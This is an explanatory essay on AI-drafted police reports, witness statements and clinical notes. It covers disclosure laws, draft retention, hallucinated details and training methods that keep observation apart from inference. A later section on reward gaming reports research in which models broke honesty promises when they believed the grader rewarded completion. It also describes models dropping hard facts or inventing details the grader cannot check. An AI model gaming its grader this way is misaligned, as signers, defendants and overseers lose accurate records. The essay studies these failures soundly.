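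Under a separate provision, no AI-assisted draft counts as the officer's statement until it becomes the signed official report. This should make it harder for a lawyer to confront an officer with the software's mistake as if it were the officer's earlier account. But the provision doesn't make the draft secret, and the section has no rule on when the defence may see it. Vendors may not sell or share the data, but they can use it to fix faults and improve accuracy.

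Public defenders sponsored the bill, and California's police chiefs and main police officers' association opposed it. In *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, from the Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín, the head of the public defenders' association argues that judges, juries and the accused "deserve to know who wrote the police report". Arreguín, the bill's author, told the committee that existing products already had the footers, the audit trails and the saved recordings. He didn't mention saved first drafts, which the most popular product was deleting at the time.

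Utah passed its law first. According to EFF, SB 180 requires a disclaimer on any police report containing AI-generated content and requires the officer to certify that they checked the report for accuracy. These are sensible minimum requirements, but a court could still face Fenzel's question about a report that meets both.

### What Draft One keeps now

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation of Draft One based on police records and Axon's manuals. EFF found that the software still kept neither the AI's draft nor a record of the officer's changes. An Axon product manager had said in a recorded discussion that this was "by design" because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors.

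Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, arguing that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report they type. EFF replied that a typed report has one author, while a Draft One report has two. EFF's argument is stronger, because without saved drafts a reader may not be able to tell whether the officer or the software invented a threat that appears in a Draft One report.

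Axon (2025) describes a process the company can use to study edits for its own purposes. In this process, one language model summarises the edits to a draft, another removes personal data, and Axon keeps the resulting insights indefinitely.

The company has since changed the product. The table compares EFF's findings with the user guide of May 2026.

| EFF's finding in July 2025 | Position in the May 2026 guide |
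|---|---|
| Draft One deletes the AI's first draft | A US department can choose to keep it, but the setting is off by default |
| No record shows what the officer changed | Still none; Draft One doesn't save edited versions |
| A department can't export a list of everyone who used Draft One | A usage report covers all users across Axon's products |
| Logs show little more than a request for a draft and a signed acknowledgement | Logs also identify the recordings used, the type of incident and whether the officer added narration |

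Axon scheduled the setting that saves drafts for release in December 2025, just before the California law took effect, and describes it as a response to new legislation. With the setting on, a California department can meet the rule on first drafts, and the logs contain both items required in the audit trail. If the department leaves the setting off, it needs another way to keep the drafts.

A second setting deletes a saved draft once the department has deleted all the recordings it was based on. California requires departments to keep the draft as long as the report, which may be longer than they keep the recordings, and Axon advises departments in that position not to use the setting. Redacting the narrative when partly sealing a case can also erase the draft, unless the department downloads a copy first.

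The saved draft is the version the officer saw before inserting it into the report. It doesn't include the deliberate errors that some departments have the software add, so nobody will mistake one of them for a hallucination. But the guide doesn't explain which version the software keeps if the officer asks for a longer draft or adds details and tries again. California's definition refers to the initial narrative, so the safest course is to keep every version the AI produced.

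### Affidavits and witness statements

Some courts have much stricter rules for documents that contain a witness's evidence. The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in a practice note that took effect in February 2025, bars using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements, and requires these documents to state that it was not used that way. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, consulted in early 2026 on a similar declaration for trial witness statements. Courts are still revising such rules, so anyone preparing an affidavit should check the current text.

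The reason for treating these documents differently is that they exist to record the witness's own account. A police officer who uses Draft One is at least reviewing a draft of their own report, whereas a victim who signs a statement, often about a traumatic event, is reviewing text that software wrote and a police officer or lawyer edited.

Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, set out what can follow from an error in such a statement. They considered 15 policing tasks in England and Wales, identified 17 risks and gave 42 examples of their effects. The effects are mostly reasoned scenarios, so the work doesn't show how often they happen, but it explains well why one added detail can help or harm the prosecution. The detail might persuade prosecutors to bring a charge in a weak case they should have dropped, or the defence in a strong case might discover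 it and use it to discredit everything else the witness said.

The developers of ADA, the assistant in Hertfordshire Constabulary's pilot with victims of domestic abuse, kept a log of its errors that includes real examples of such details. One draft described a woman as "of average height" with brown hair, although nobody had described her. Another described a man as having a known history of violence, which nobody had mentioned in the interview. A third put a threat at around 18:00, although the witness had given no time.

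The most troubling entry concerned two people outside a house. In the draft, the witness stated that the weather was clear and that nothing obstructed the view, but neither detail came from the interview. Courts consider these conditions when deciding whether to trust an identification, so ADA's additions strengthened the evidence at the point where a defence lawyer would test it.

ADA could also change the character of an event. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird print disguised extracts from an AI statement and an officer's statement based on the same interview. In the officer's version, a man put his hands around the victim's neck for a few seconds without squeezing. In ADA's version, he was "attempting to strangle me". The officer's version also has the man knocking the phone from the victim's hand during an emergency call, whereas in ADA's he took the phone and disconnected the call. A reader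 can't tell which version is closer to the interview without seeing it, but the differences could affect the charge.

The pilot tested an early version, and invented details became less common as the developers worked on it. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird still considered subtle errors the biggest risk, because an officer checking under time pressure could miss them. Officers were meant to stay on the call until the witness had signed, but in practice they broke off between the interview and the finished statement. This is unfortunate because the witness is best placed to object to an invented detail, ideally while the interview is still fresh.

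Deleting an invented detail before anyone signs doesn't fully solve the problem. Prosecutors in England and Wales have to list relevant material that they don't intend to use, and Calder and colleagues argue that the faulty draft belongs on that list. A defence lawyer could then suggest that the witness had first described a woman of average height and later withdrawn the description, even though it came only from the software. The recording is the witness's best protection because it would show that they never mentioned her height, so the witness is worst placed if the police keep the draft but delete the recording.

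California's provision on the status of drafts partly addresses this problem, but only for officers' statements. Calder and colleagues found no consensus in England and Wales on how to treat drafts and other intermediate material. They also warn that a long series of drafts could look as though the police had influenced the witness. If several officers use the same assistant, their statements could become nearly identical, which would let the defence suggest collusion. Software that removes swear words is also a problem, because the exact words can be evidence of an offence.

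Tracing also takes work. The Hertfordshire evaluators expected that, in each case that went to court, an officer would have to report at least three additional documents to prosecutors, redact them and supply them on request.

Police forces in England seem to be treating witness evidence as a separate category. In June 2026, Essex Police were testing Draft One only on material from officers, according to the Essex Data Ethics Committee's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2026). The committee advised further targeted testing before any use with victims and witnesses. VinciWorks, which sells compliance training, reports that the national body Police.AI told some forces to stop using commercial tools to turn officers' interviews into court statements until they had proper assessments and safeguards.

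### Clinical notes

California's police law doesn't apply to clinicians, who have different duties. A clinician who signs a note usually answers for it to patients, employers and a professional regulator, so they should correct the draft before signing. If they find an error later, they should add a dated correction and leave the original entry visible. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a doctor told California legislators about an HIV-positive patient who mentioned pine needles in their yard and was described by the AI as an "intravenous drug user". A notice that AI had helped with the note would not have protected that patient, because the next doctor would still have read the false history. The clinic may also need the recording or transcript to show what the patient said.

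### Ban, disclose or trace

The strongest argument for a ban is that it gives up very little, since a randomised trial found no time savings from Draft One. Signers also miss errors, and one invented detail can put someone in jail. Prosecutors can enforce a ban quickly. In 2024, King County prosecutors told police they would not accept AI-assisted reports, GeekWire reported. Fair and Just Prosecution also raises concerns about bias, privacy and public trust.

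But a ban works only if prosecutors can tell when somebody has broken it. An officer can paste notes into an ordinary chatbot and copy out the result, leaving the department with no draft, log or notice. A ban would also take help away from some people who need it. In Hertfordshire, officers with dyslexia or other writing difficulties were more enthusiastic about ADA than other officers and estimated that it saved them more time.

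Disclosure takes almost no effort and makes AI-assisted reports easy to find, a benefit its critics tend to overlook. When EFF asked for such reports, the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office searched for the words "Draft One" in its standard notice and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, didn't require a notice and couldn't produce a list. If a product had been inventing admissions for a month, Palm Beach could use the notice to find the affected cases.

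The Arizona case also shows how disclosure can backfire. The trooper disclosed the software and lost the probable cause finding, but would probably have kept it by not disclosing. When courts penalise disclosure and nobody checks for undisclosed use, officers learn to hide it. Disclosure should therefore be compulsory, and supervisors should check the disclosure notices against the software's usage logs.

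Tracing is the only one of these approaches that lets someone who doubts a particular sentence check it. It also protects honest signers. An officer accused of letting the software invent a smell of alcohol can point to the note they dictated before the draft existed. Tracing creates work and means keeping sensitive recordings for longer, which are valid objections. But Axon's worry about "disclosure headaches" is a poor reason to delete a draft, because those headaches come from material that a defendant may have a right to see.

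For police reports, compulsory disclosure and tracing are better than a ban, provided the department can produce the records when a court asks. For affidavits and witness statements, a ban on AI-written prose is reasonable for now, because the witness rarely chose the software and even a small change of wording can alter the evidence. A department that wants to save typing can record and transcribe the interview, if the court's rules allow it, and have a person write the statement.

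### What to retain

A department, clinic or law firm should keep these items for as long as it keeps the signed document, unless privacy or retention rules require deleting any of them sooner. The last column covers only California's section 13663, and other laws may require more.

| Keep | What it can settle | Required by section 13663? |
|---|---|---|
| The original recording | What people actually said | The audit trail must identify it; the section sets no period for keeping it |
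| The transcript the assistant used, with its version | Whether an error came from speech recognition or from drafting | No |
| The signer's notes, dictation and answers to questions, with times | Which facts the signer supplied, and whether they did so before seeing a draft | No |
| The first AI draft | What the software wrote before anyone edited it | Yes |
| Any later AI drafts | Whether the software changed its account when asked to try again | No |
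| Each edit, with its author and time | Who introduced or removed a detail | No |
| The source and evidence link for each statement | What supports a disputed sentence | No |
| The name of the AI program | Which documents a faulty product might have affected | Yes, in the report itself |
| The program's version, settings and instructions | Whether an update or a local setting caused an error | No |
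| The name of the person who used the AI | Whom to question about the draft | Yes |
| The signed document, with its notice and signature | What the signer finally vouched for | Yes, as the official report |

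## Training models to keep observation and inference apart

Saved drafts and edit logs help people trace an invented detail after someone has signed the document. Training can make such details rarer and teach a model to mark its inferences. Developers first have to decide exactly what the model should do, because the standards AI companies publish only partly cover drafting.

### What the published standards cover

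Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that the company's model, Claude, should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true and should not convey beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. Claude should also never try to create a false impression, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis. A note can mislead in this way if it lists a temperature taken at home among the vital signs measured at the clinic.

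However, these honesty rules cover only Claude's sincere assertions, not performative ones, which both sides know don't directly express Claude's views, such as a persuasive essay or a line in a role-play. The rules don't settle which kind of assertion a police report drafted in the officer's voice makes. Nobody thinks "I smelled alcohol" describes Claude's own experience, so the sentence looks performative. But the officer will reasonably take the draft as Claude's account of what the recording and notes contain, and on that reading an invented smell is a false assertion. The constitution's rules on harm also cover deceptive "artifacts", including summaries, but a model that fills in a dose has usually made a mistake rather than tried to deceive anyone.

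The calibration rule doesn't help with sources either, because it concerns only how sure Claude is.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of an error in carrying out a task, and lists expressing uncertainty among the remedies. It also ranks instructions by authority. Guidelines rank lowest and can give way to context even if nobody explicitly overrides them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that in the February 2025 version the instructions to state assumptions and express uncertainty were guidelines, while "Do not lie" ranked higher. That low rank is a weakness for drafting, because a template with a heading for examination findings, or a vendor's instruction to write a complete note, could count as context that overrides these guidelines.

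OpenAI updated the Spec on 18 August 2026. The company's *Model Release Notes* mention clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both could help if, for example, an officer's notes refer to a refusal that isn't in the recording. The release notes don't mention documents that somebody else will sign.

OpenAI calls the Spec a target and doesn't claim that its models already meet it. In OpenAI's own tests, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance, but these scores don't measure how well the models would follow any single rule while drafting.

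A developer of a drafting assistant therefore needs a more specific rule, such as "In the signer's voice, write only what the source record shows that the signer saw, heard, did, measured or concluded. Attribute what other people said. Mark everything else."

### How training encourages guessing

Example documents written by people can teach a model to invent facts. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, studied summaries that doctors wrote for patients leaving hospital. The doctors often included facts that were missing from the notes the researchers paired with each summary. This was usually good practice, since a doctor may know something that nobody wrote down. But a model trained on these pairs learns to add facts that aren't in the notes, and it makes them up.

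Training a model on documents written by experts can make it add more unsupported content. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B turned hospital notes into discharge instructions. Clinicians found 29 hallucinations in its output when the researchers only prompted it, and 57 after they trained it on instructions written by clinicians. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11 and unsupported medications from 1 to 8. Although the trained model's output was less reliable, clinicians rated it as more fluent, with the average rating rising from 4.05 to 4.53.

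Scoring drafts by how complete they look has a similar effect, since reviewers like those in Palm and colleagues' study can prefer a fuller note despite its hallucinations. Software that compares a draft with a finished reference note has the same problem, because a guess might match the reference but a marker for missing information won't.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace much of the problem to tests that never reward "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave it no credit. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

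Kalai and colleagues also show why a model makes such errors before anyone trains it on tests. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out. They prove, for example, that if 20% of these facts appear only once in the training data, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least 20% of them wrong. The dose a GP chose for a patient is a similar fact, but it doesn't appear in the training data at all, so the assistant can get it only from the source record or the GP.

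### When an answer is worth giving

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalise wrong answers. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. If the model has a probability p of being right, then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p). The −pt on each side cancels, leaving p > t. So the model should answer only when its confidence, p, is above the threshold, t.

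With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 points. A model that is 95% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 points. At 80%, its expected score is 0.80 − 0.20 × 9 = −1.00, so it should abstain. At exactly 90%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions, so that one model can be cautious in some tasks and bolder in others. Models may follow such instructions only partly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports question-answering experiments in which Gemma 27B weighted its own confidence, relative to the stated threshold, only about two thirds as heavily as it should have. With no stated threshold, it tended to answer when its confidence was above about 39%, which is far too low a bar for a document someone will sign.

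Most work on abstention uses questions with short answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes factuality errors, which conflict with what is known about the world, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the material the model was given. Its experiments test short factual answers without supplied documents. A drafting assistant, however, mainly needs to avoid faithfulness errors, because general knowledge can't show what happened in a particular room.

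*CalibraRL* (2026) is closer to drafting, because its model must answer from supplied documents or write "I don't know". It estimates the model's confidence from the average probability of the answer's tokens (words or parts of words). This measure would be a poor guide for clinical notes, because a stock phrase such as "Alert, in no acute distress" can score highly whether or not anyone looked at the patient.

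### Scoring source and truth separately

Kalai and colleagues' rule can discourage guesses, but it can't teach a model to separate inferences from observations, because it scores only whether an answer is right. In the invented telephone consultation, the GP never named a condition. Suppose the model is 98% sure that the patient has shingles. With t = 0.9, writing "Diagnosis: shingles" has an expected score of 0.98 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.80, so the rule rewards the model for attributing to the GP a diagnosis she never made.

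Raising the threshold would cause a different problem, because the model would then omit uncertain observations. The officer who watched a car pull away at dusk thought it was dark blue. If there is a 70% chance that he was right, the stricter rule would have the model leave out the color, even though he observed it.

A better reward gives each statement two scores. The source score is +1 if the draft correctly shows where the statement came from and −9 if it doesn't. The truth score uses Kalai and colleagues' values of +1 and −9. An inference or filled-in detail gets +1 if it is true, while an observed or reported statement gets +1 if it matches what the signer or speaker said, including any doubts. The model can then write "I think the car was dark blue" without knowing the car's real colour.

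Gap markers get no truth score. Their source score is +1 if the record lacks a detail the document needs, and −1 if the record contains it, because an unnecessary marker wastes the signer's time.

The table applies this to the telephone note, assuming that the model is 98% sure of the content of every statement:

| What the recording contains | What the assistant writes | Truth score | Source score | Total |
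|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and a prescription, but no diagnosis | "Diagnosis: shingles" | +0.80 | −9 | −8.20 |
| The same | A suggestion beside the note, labelled as an inference | +0.80 | +1 | +1.80 |
| The patient's reading from his own thermometer | "Temperature 37.9°C" under vital signs | +0.80 | −9 | −8.20 |
| The same | "He reports a reading of 37.9°C on his own thermometer" | +0.80 | +1 | +1.80 |
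| The same | A gap marker | 0 | −1 | −1.00 |
| A prescription, but no dose | The usual dose | +0.80 | −9 | −8.20 |
| The same | A gap marker | 0 | +1 | +1.00 |

A scorer that checked only truth would give each of the five statements +0.80. The values are illustrative. A larger source penalty would require higher confidence in a statement's source before the model writes it, just as a larger t requires higher confidence that an answer is right.

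Scoring requires known correct answers, which ordinary recordings often can't provide. Developers could use scripted consultations or staged traffic stops, where they know what happened, who saw it and what the microphone picked up. They should also track the two scores separately, since the total can rise even as the number of mislabelled statements grows.

### Prompts that ask for evidence

The easiest method is to change the model's instructions. *ASCRIBE* (Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues, 2026) tests a prompt that makes the model list facts before it writes a clinical note. For each fact, the model quotes a short supporting passage from the transcript and rates the fact's clinical importance. It then writes the note with both the list and the transcript available.

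They also compared this prompt with several kinds of training on the same task of writing notes from real Thai outpatient consultations. The table shows results for a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, on 50 consultations. Grounding is the percentage of statements in the notes that an LLM judge found explicitly supported by the transcript. Completeness is the percentage of facts on a reference list that appeared in the notes.

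| Method | Grounding | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 84.7 | 38.4 |
| Facts-first prompt | 87.0 | 44.2 |
| Fine-tuning, ordinary prompt | 75.1 | 46.6 |
| Fine-tuning, facts-first prompt | 79.3 | 46.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding shared wording with a reference note | 86.8 | 33.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding similar meaning to a reference note | 81.4 | 48.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding grounding, completeness and correct fact lists | 87.1 | 62.1 |

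The grounding score counts every inference as an error, even a reasonable one, so it discourages models from adding diagnoses that nobody stated. But it doesn't reward a model for labelling its inferences.

The facts-first prompt also helped much larger models. On a second set of 44 consultations, it raised GPT-5.4's grounding from 92.5 to 98.3 and its completeness from 55.7 to 62.6. Asking a model to reason freely, step by step, was less reliable. On the first set, it lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's grounding from 83.5 to 81.0 and barely changed GPT-5.4's. *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026), which tested three leading models on clinical notes, also concludes that built-in reasoning doesn't reliably improve the notes and can make them substantially worse.

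These gains seem to conflict with Asgari and colleagues' finding that extracting facts first led to more errors. One likely reason is that Kalavantavanich and colleagues kept the context. Each fact had to make sense on its own and had a quotation attached, and the model could still read the whole transcript.

To separate sources, the list should also record who supplied each fact and how they knew it. It should include missing details, because a list of facts found in the transcript would omit a dose that nobody mentioned. A developer can give the model a fixed set of questions for each type of document, such as "What dose did the clinician state?", and allow "not stated" as an answer.

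### Fine-tuning on labelled drafts

Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of the desired output, lowered grounding from 84.7 to 75.1 with the ordinary prompt in Kalavantavanich and colleagues' experiment. Language models had written the example notes from the transcripts, so doctors' extra knowledge can't explain the drop. The model may have learned to imitate the style of a full note more easily than to check each statement.

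Better examples help. Hegselmann and colleagues had two medical students mark the unsupported facts in 100 doctor-written summaries, then removed or replaced those facts. Llama 2 averaged 2.60 hallucinations per summary after training on the originals and 1.55 after training on the cleaned versions. It left out about as many important facts either way. GPT-4 received five examples in its prompt instead of training. It averaged 0.70 hallucinations with the original examples, 0.40 with the cleaned ones and 0.45 with none. The tests covered only 20 patients and used older models, but they suggest that a capable model may do better with no examples than with ones that contain unsupported facts.

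When a training example for a document that people sign contains an unsupported fact, replacing the fact is sometimes better than deleting it. If a doctor's note mentions a swollen joint that nobody described aloud, the example should have a gap marker or an open question in place of that finding. Deleting the finding would teach the model that the note doesn't need one.

Each remaining statement can carry a label for its source and a link to its evidence. Kalavantavanich and colleagues tried something similar by training the model to list facts and quotations before writing the note, though their labels recorded each fact's importance rather than its source. This raised grounding from 75.1 to 79.3 when they trained on real consultations but lowered it from 80.9 to 77.2 when they used synthetic ones, so quotations alone evidently don't guarantee improvement.

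### Paired examples with a fact removed

A developer can more directly teach a model to tell known details from unknown ones by using pairs of source records that differ in only one fact. In one version of the telephone call, the GP says "eight hundred milligrams, five times a day, for a week", and the correct note gives that dose. In the other, she says only that she is sending a prescription, and the correct note has a gap marker in place of the dose.

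The model has to check the recording to get both notes right, because always writing the usual dose or always leaving a marker would get one of them wrong. Developers should therefore count a pair as correct only if both notes are right. A model that always fills in the usual dose would get half of the individual notes right but none of the pairs.

The same method can teach other distinctions:

| Change to the source record | Change to the correct draft |
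|---|---|
| The clinician, not the patient, describes the blisters after looking at them | "Patient describes blisters" becomes an examination finding |
| "I've taken your blood" replaces "Please book a blood test" | A request becomes a completed test |
| A lorry drowns out the driver's answer about medication | A reported answer becomes a gap marker |
| Somebody removes a remark about the weather | Nothing changes |

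Without the last row, a model could learn to add a marker whenever a conversation seems to be missing something. Developers also have to remove every trace of the fact. If the GP later says "so that's five a day", the shortened recording still contains part of the dose.

The clinical training experiments described here used ordinary notes rather than pairs like these, so they don't show how much the pairs would help.

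### Preference training

In preference training, developers train a model on pairs of drafts to make the better one more likely. Kuthpadi Seethakantha and colleagues created these pairs automatically. Software flagged unsupported content in a summary, the model revised the summary, and the researchers treated the revision as the better draft. Llama-3.1-8B produced 15 hallucinations after training on these pairs, compared with 29 when only prompted.

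The improvement did not extend to statements that contradicted the source notes. These accounted for 8 of the original 29 hallucinations, and there were still 8 after training. The software that produced the best results links medical terms in the summary to terms in the source. It can flag a drug that is not in the source, but it may not detect when the summary reports a planned test as completed, because both texts mention the same test.

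Discharge instructions summarise existing notes, so the researchers didn't test whether preference training teaches a model to track who said what in a conversation. A developer could train for this with pairs of drafts that differ only in attribution. "The shopkeeper said the man had a knife" would be the better draft and "The man had a knife" the worse one. The better draft should be the shorter one in some pairs, or the model may just learn to write longer sentences.

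### Reinforcement learning with claim-level checks

In reinforcement learning, the model writes drafts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring drafts more likely. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B write three notes for each doctor-patient conversation. GPT-4o split each note into claims and checked them against the conversation. The reward combined claim precision (the share of the note's claims that the conversation supported) and claim recall (the share of the conversation's facts that appeared in the note).

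Training cut the share of unsupported claims from about 16% to about 10% (precision rose from 0.844 to 0.899) and raised recall from 0.646 to 0.692. The same tool provided both the reward and the final score, so the model may partly have learned to score well on that tool. When GPT-5 compared the trained and untrained models' notes on another set of conversations, it rated the trained model's notes higher for completeness but was almost evenly split on factuality, although it counted fewer hallucinations in them.

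Kalavantavanich and colleagues also used a reward that checked individual statements, along with the model's list of facts. Their best results look more impressive beside fine-tuning than beside the same facts-first prompt with no training, which is the fairer comparison. Training barely changed grounding, from 87.0 to 87.1, but raised completeness from 44.2 to 62.1. On the second set of consultations, grounding rose a little more, from 87.0 to 89.4. The model mainly learned to include more facts without increasing the share that were unsupported.

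Those scores come from transcripts typed by people. When the researchers used transcripts from speech recognition instead, the grounding score of a model trained with their reward fell to 72.7. An assistant trained only on clean transcripts may therefore be least reliable in the noisy encounters where police need it most.

All of these rewards measure whether the source record supports a statement, but none gives separate credit for attributing it correctly. Adding the source score described earlier would require a grader that can tell a patient's description from a doctor's finding. If the grader accepts every medically reasonable inference, as the inference-aware judge in Vachhani and colleagues' study does, training will teach the model to write those inferences as facts.

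### How a model can game the reward

A model trained this way learns whatever earns points, which may not be what the developer wanted. If a document needs 20 details and the recording contains 17 of them, a draft that marks all 20 gets 3 − 17 = −14 points under the scoring above, so the model doesn't gain by marking everything. But it could still collect points by adding markers for details that nobody needs, such as the condition of a driving licence. The developer should list the required details before training and penalise markers for anything else.

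It is harder to stop a model from dropping difficult facts. If eight of a draft's ten statements are supported, its precision is 80%. Deleting the other two raises it to 100%, even if one was a garbled version of a real allergy. Similarly, when Kalavantavanich and colleagues rewarded shared wording with a reference note, grounding rose slightly, from 84.7 to 86.8, but completeness fell from 38.4 to 33.9. An omission should carry a larger penalty than an unnecessary marker, for example −2 instead of −1, because the signer can see a marker.

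Rewarding completeness creates the opposite risk, that a model will list everything plausible. In *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations*, Olev and Alumäe (2026) trained models to write notes that contained the same medical concepts as reference notes. They worried that the models would pad their notes with likely concepts, but the notes stayed at about 295 words, and an LLM judge found that only 0.08% of the larger model's claims were hallucinated. It probably helped that the reward counted wrong concepts as well as missing ones. However, the conversations were synthetic, and a reward based on matching concepts doesn't distinguish blisters the patient reported from blisters found in an examination.

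Vague writing can also score well. "The GP prescribed medication" is supported, but it omits the drug's name. "The driver had been drinking earlier" avoids the risk of misreporting "maybe two beers" by leaving out the amount. Penalising all vagueness would bring back false precision, so the grader should check that the draft matches the record's level of detail.

The most worrying possibility is that a model learns to please its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They used invented documents to teach some copies of each version that the grader rewarded completing tasks, and other copies that it rewarded honesty. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

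A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More reinforcement learning made the model's honesty depend more on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

This was a coding test on an older model, so it doesn't show how often a scribe would behave this way. But a similar habit would be dangerous in drafting, because a model that attributes statements carefully when the grader can check them might still invent freely when the grader can't. Examination findings are an obvious risk, since doctors often examine patients silently and a grader with only the transcript can't show that a finding was invented.

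Adding more training examples may not fix this. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that follows the grader's preferences and one that follows the developer's intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended. They also found that rewarding cheating can make a model follow the grader's preferences more. When another model, gpt-oss-120b, was trained to cheat on tests, it shifted its behaviour towards those preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. A developer who finds that a drafting model has been gaming its reward should therefore fix the reward and retrain from an earlier version, because correcting only the behaviour they noticed may leave the model's tendency to game rewards in place.

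## Testing whether the separation works

A drafting model that has learned what its grader rewards will score well with that grader, so developers need a test that wasn't used in training. Buyers need one too, because a single error rate doesn't show whether a product separates observation from inference.

### Four measures, plus omissions

For each encounter, the tester writes an answer key before seeing any draft. The key lists what the signer observed, what the source record only implies, and which details the document needs but the record lacks. Comparing the draft with the key gives four measures:

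share of inferences marked = inferred statements marked as inferred ÷ all inferred statements

over-marking = observed statements marked as inferred ÷ all observed statements

share of gaps kept = unsupported details left as gap markers ÷ all unsupported details

unobserved share = plain assertions of things the signer did not observe ÷ all plain assertions

A plain assertion is a statement in the signer's own voice with no attribution or marker. Readers will assume the signer knows it first-hand.

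Suppose a batch of drafts covers 200 items:

| What the answer key lists | Total | Marked as inferred | Left as a gap | Asserted plainly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 140 | 14 | 0 | 126 |
| Inferred | 40 | 28 | 0 | 12 |
| No support in the record | 20 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| All | 200 | 42 | 8 | 150 |

The assistant marked 70% of the inferences (28 of 40), wrongly marked 10% of the observations (14 of 140) and left 40% of the gaps unfilled (8 of 20). Of its 150 plain assertions, 24 (16%) were things the signer had not observed and so can't vouch for, and they look the same as the rest.

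Any of these figures can mislead on its own. An assistant that marked everything as inferred would have an unobserved share of zero, but its over-marking would be 100% and its drafts would be useless. The unobserved share also depends on the encounters, so a fair comparison between two products has to use the same ones. If the same assistant, with the same three rates, worked from recordings with 100 observations, 70 inferences and 30 unsupported details, its unobserved share would rise from 16% to 30% (39 of 129).

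The test also has to include enough gaps. If the assistant keeps 8 gaps out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. The uncertainty is even wider than that because errors tend to cluster within a recording.

Reported statements need their own row. A patient's description isn't a plain assertion if the draft attributes it to the patient, but it counts towards the unobserved share if the draft turns it into an examination finding.

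Omissions need a separate count because none of the four measures captures them. If the recordings also established 150 facts that the documents needed, and the drafts left out 12, the omission rate would be 8%. Combining omissions and false statements into one rate would also mix two denominators. Hossain and colleagues measured missing content against clinicians' notes, which averaged 19.1 claims each, and unsupported content against AI notes, which averaged 36.9.

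When a fact is missing from the document, the tester should also record whether the model left it out or nobody said it aloud, because a better model would help only in the first case.

### How the review standard changes the result

The instructions for judging whether statements in a draft are wrong can affect the result more than the product being tested. Fox and colleagues, whose audit of three scribes found verified errors in 31.3% of notes, tested this on 115 of those notes. Their software had proposed 1,295 possible errors in these notes, and they had the same model review each one again with the same evidence, changing only the instructions. The strict version, used in the original audit, told the model to reject a finding if it could defend the note at all. The lenient version told it to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

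| Reviewer and instructions | Possible errors verified | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Model from another developer, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, strict, with a third settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Main model, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review kept every error that the full panel had verified and added 889 more. It also made the products look nearly the same. Under the strict instructions, the share of possible errors that were verified was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient instructions, it was only 1.2 times as high, and two products swapped places in the ranking.

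Neither set of instructions gives the true rate, but the strict one seems too forgiving of text under the wrong heading to be a good test of source separation. The strict panel verified 4.3% of those possible errors, and the lenient reviewer verified 88.5%. A reviewer looking for any defence of the note could excuse a temperature taken at home but listed among the vital signs, because the number is right.

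The same choice affects the worked example. Suppose 8 of the 12 unmarked inferences contain the word "likely". A tester who accepts "likely" as a marker would report that the assistant marked 90% of its inferences instead of 70%, and the unobserved share would fall from 16% to 11% (16 of 142). The drafts would be identical, so the gain would come entirely from the tester's rule. The rule is also a poor one, because "likely shingles" still presents the diagnosis as the doctor's.

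Vendors' own figures depend on such choices too, as with Augnito's inference-aware judge. Fox and colleagues cite another vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant information, but counted a missing item as a defect only if it was major or critical. They also note that NHS England requires organisations adopting a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, without a standard for producing one. A published rate is usable only if it comes with:

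- the reviewers' exact instructions, and who or what the reviewers were
- the denominator, such as notes, sentences or statements
- the kinds of error they looked for, since a kind nobody looked for has an unknown rate, not a rate of zero
- whether a fact under the wrong heading counts as present
- the number of encounters, how the testers chose them, and the margin of error
- the product's version, or at least the date of the test

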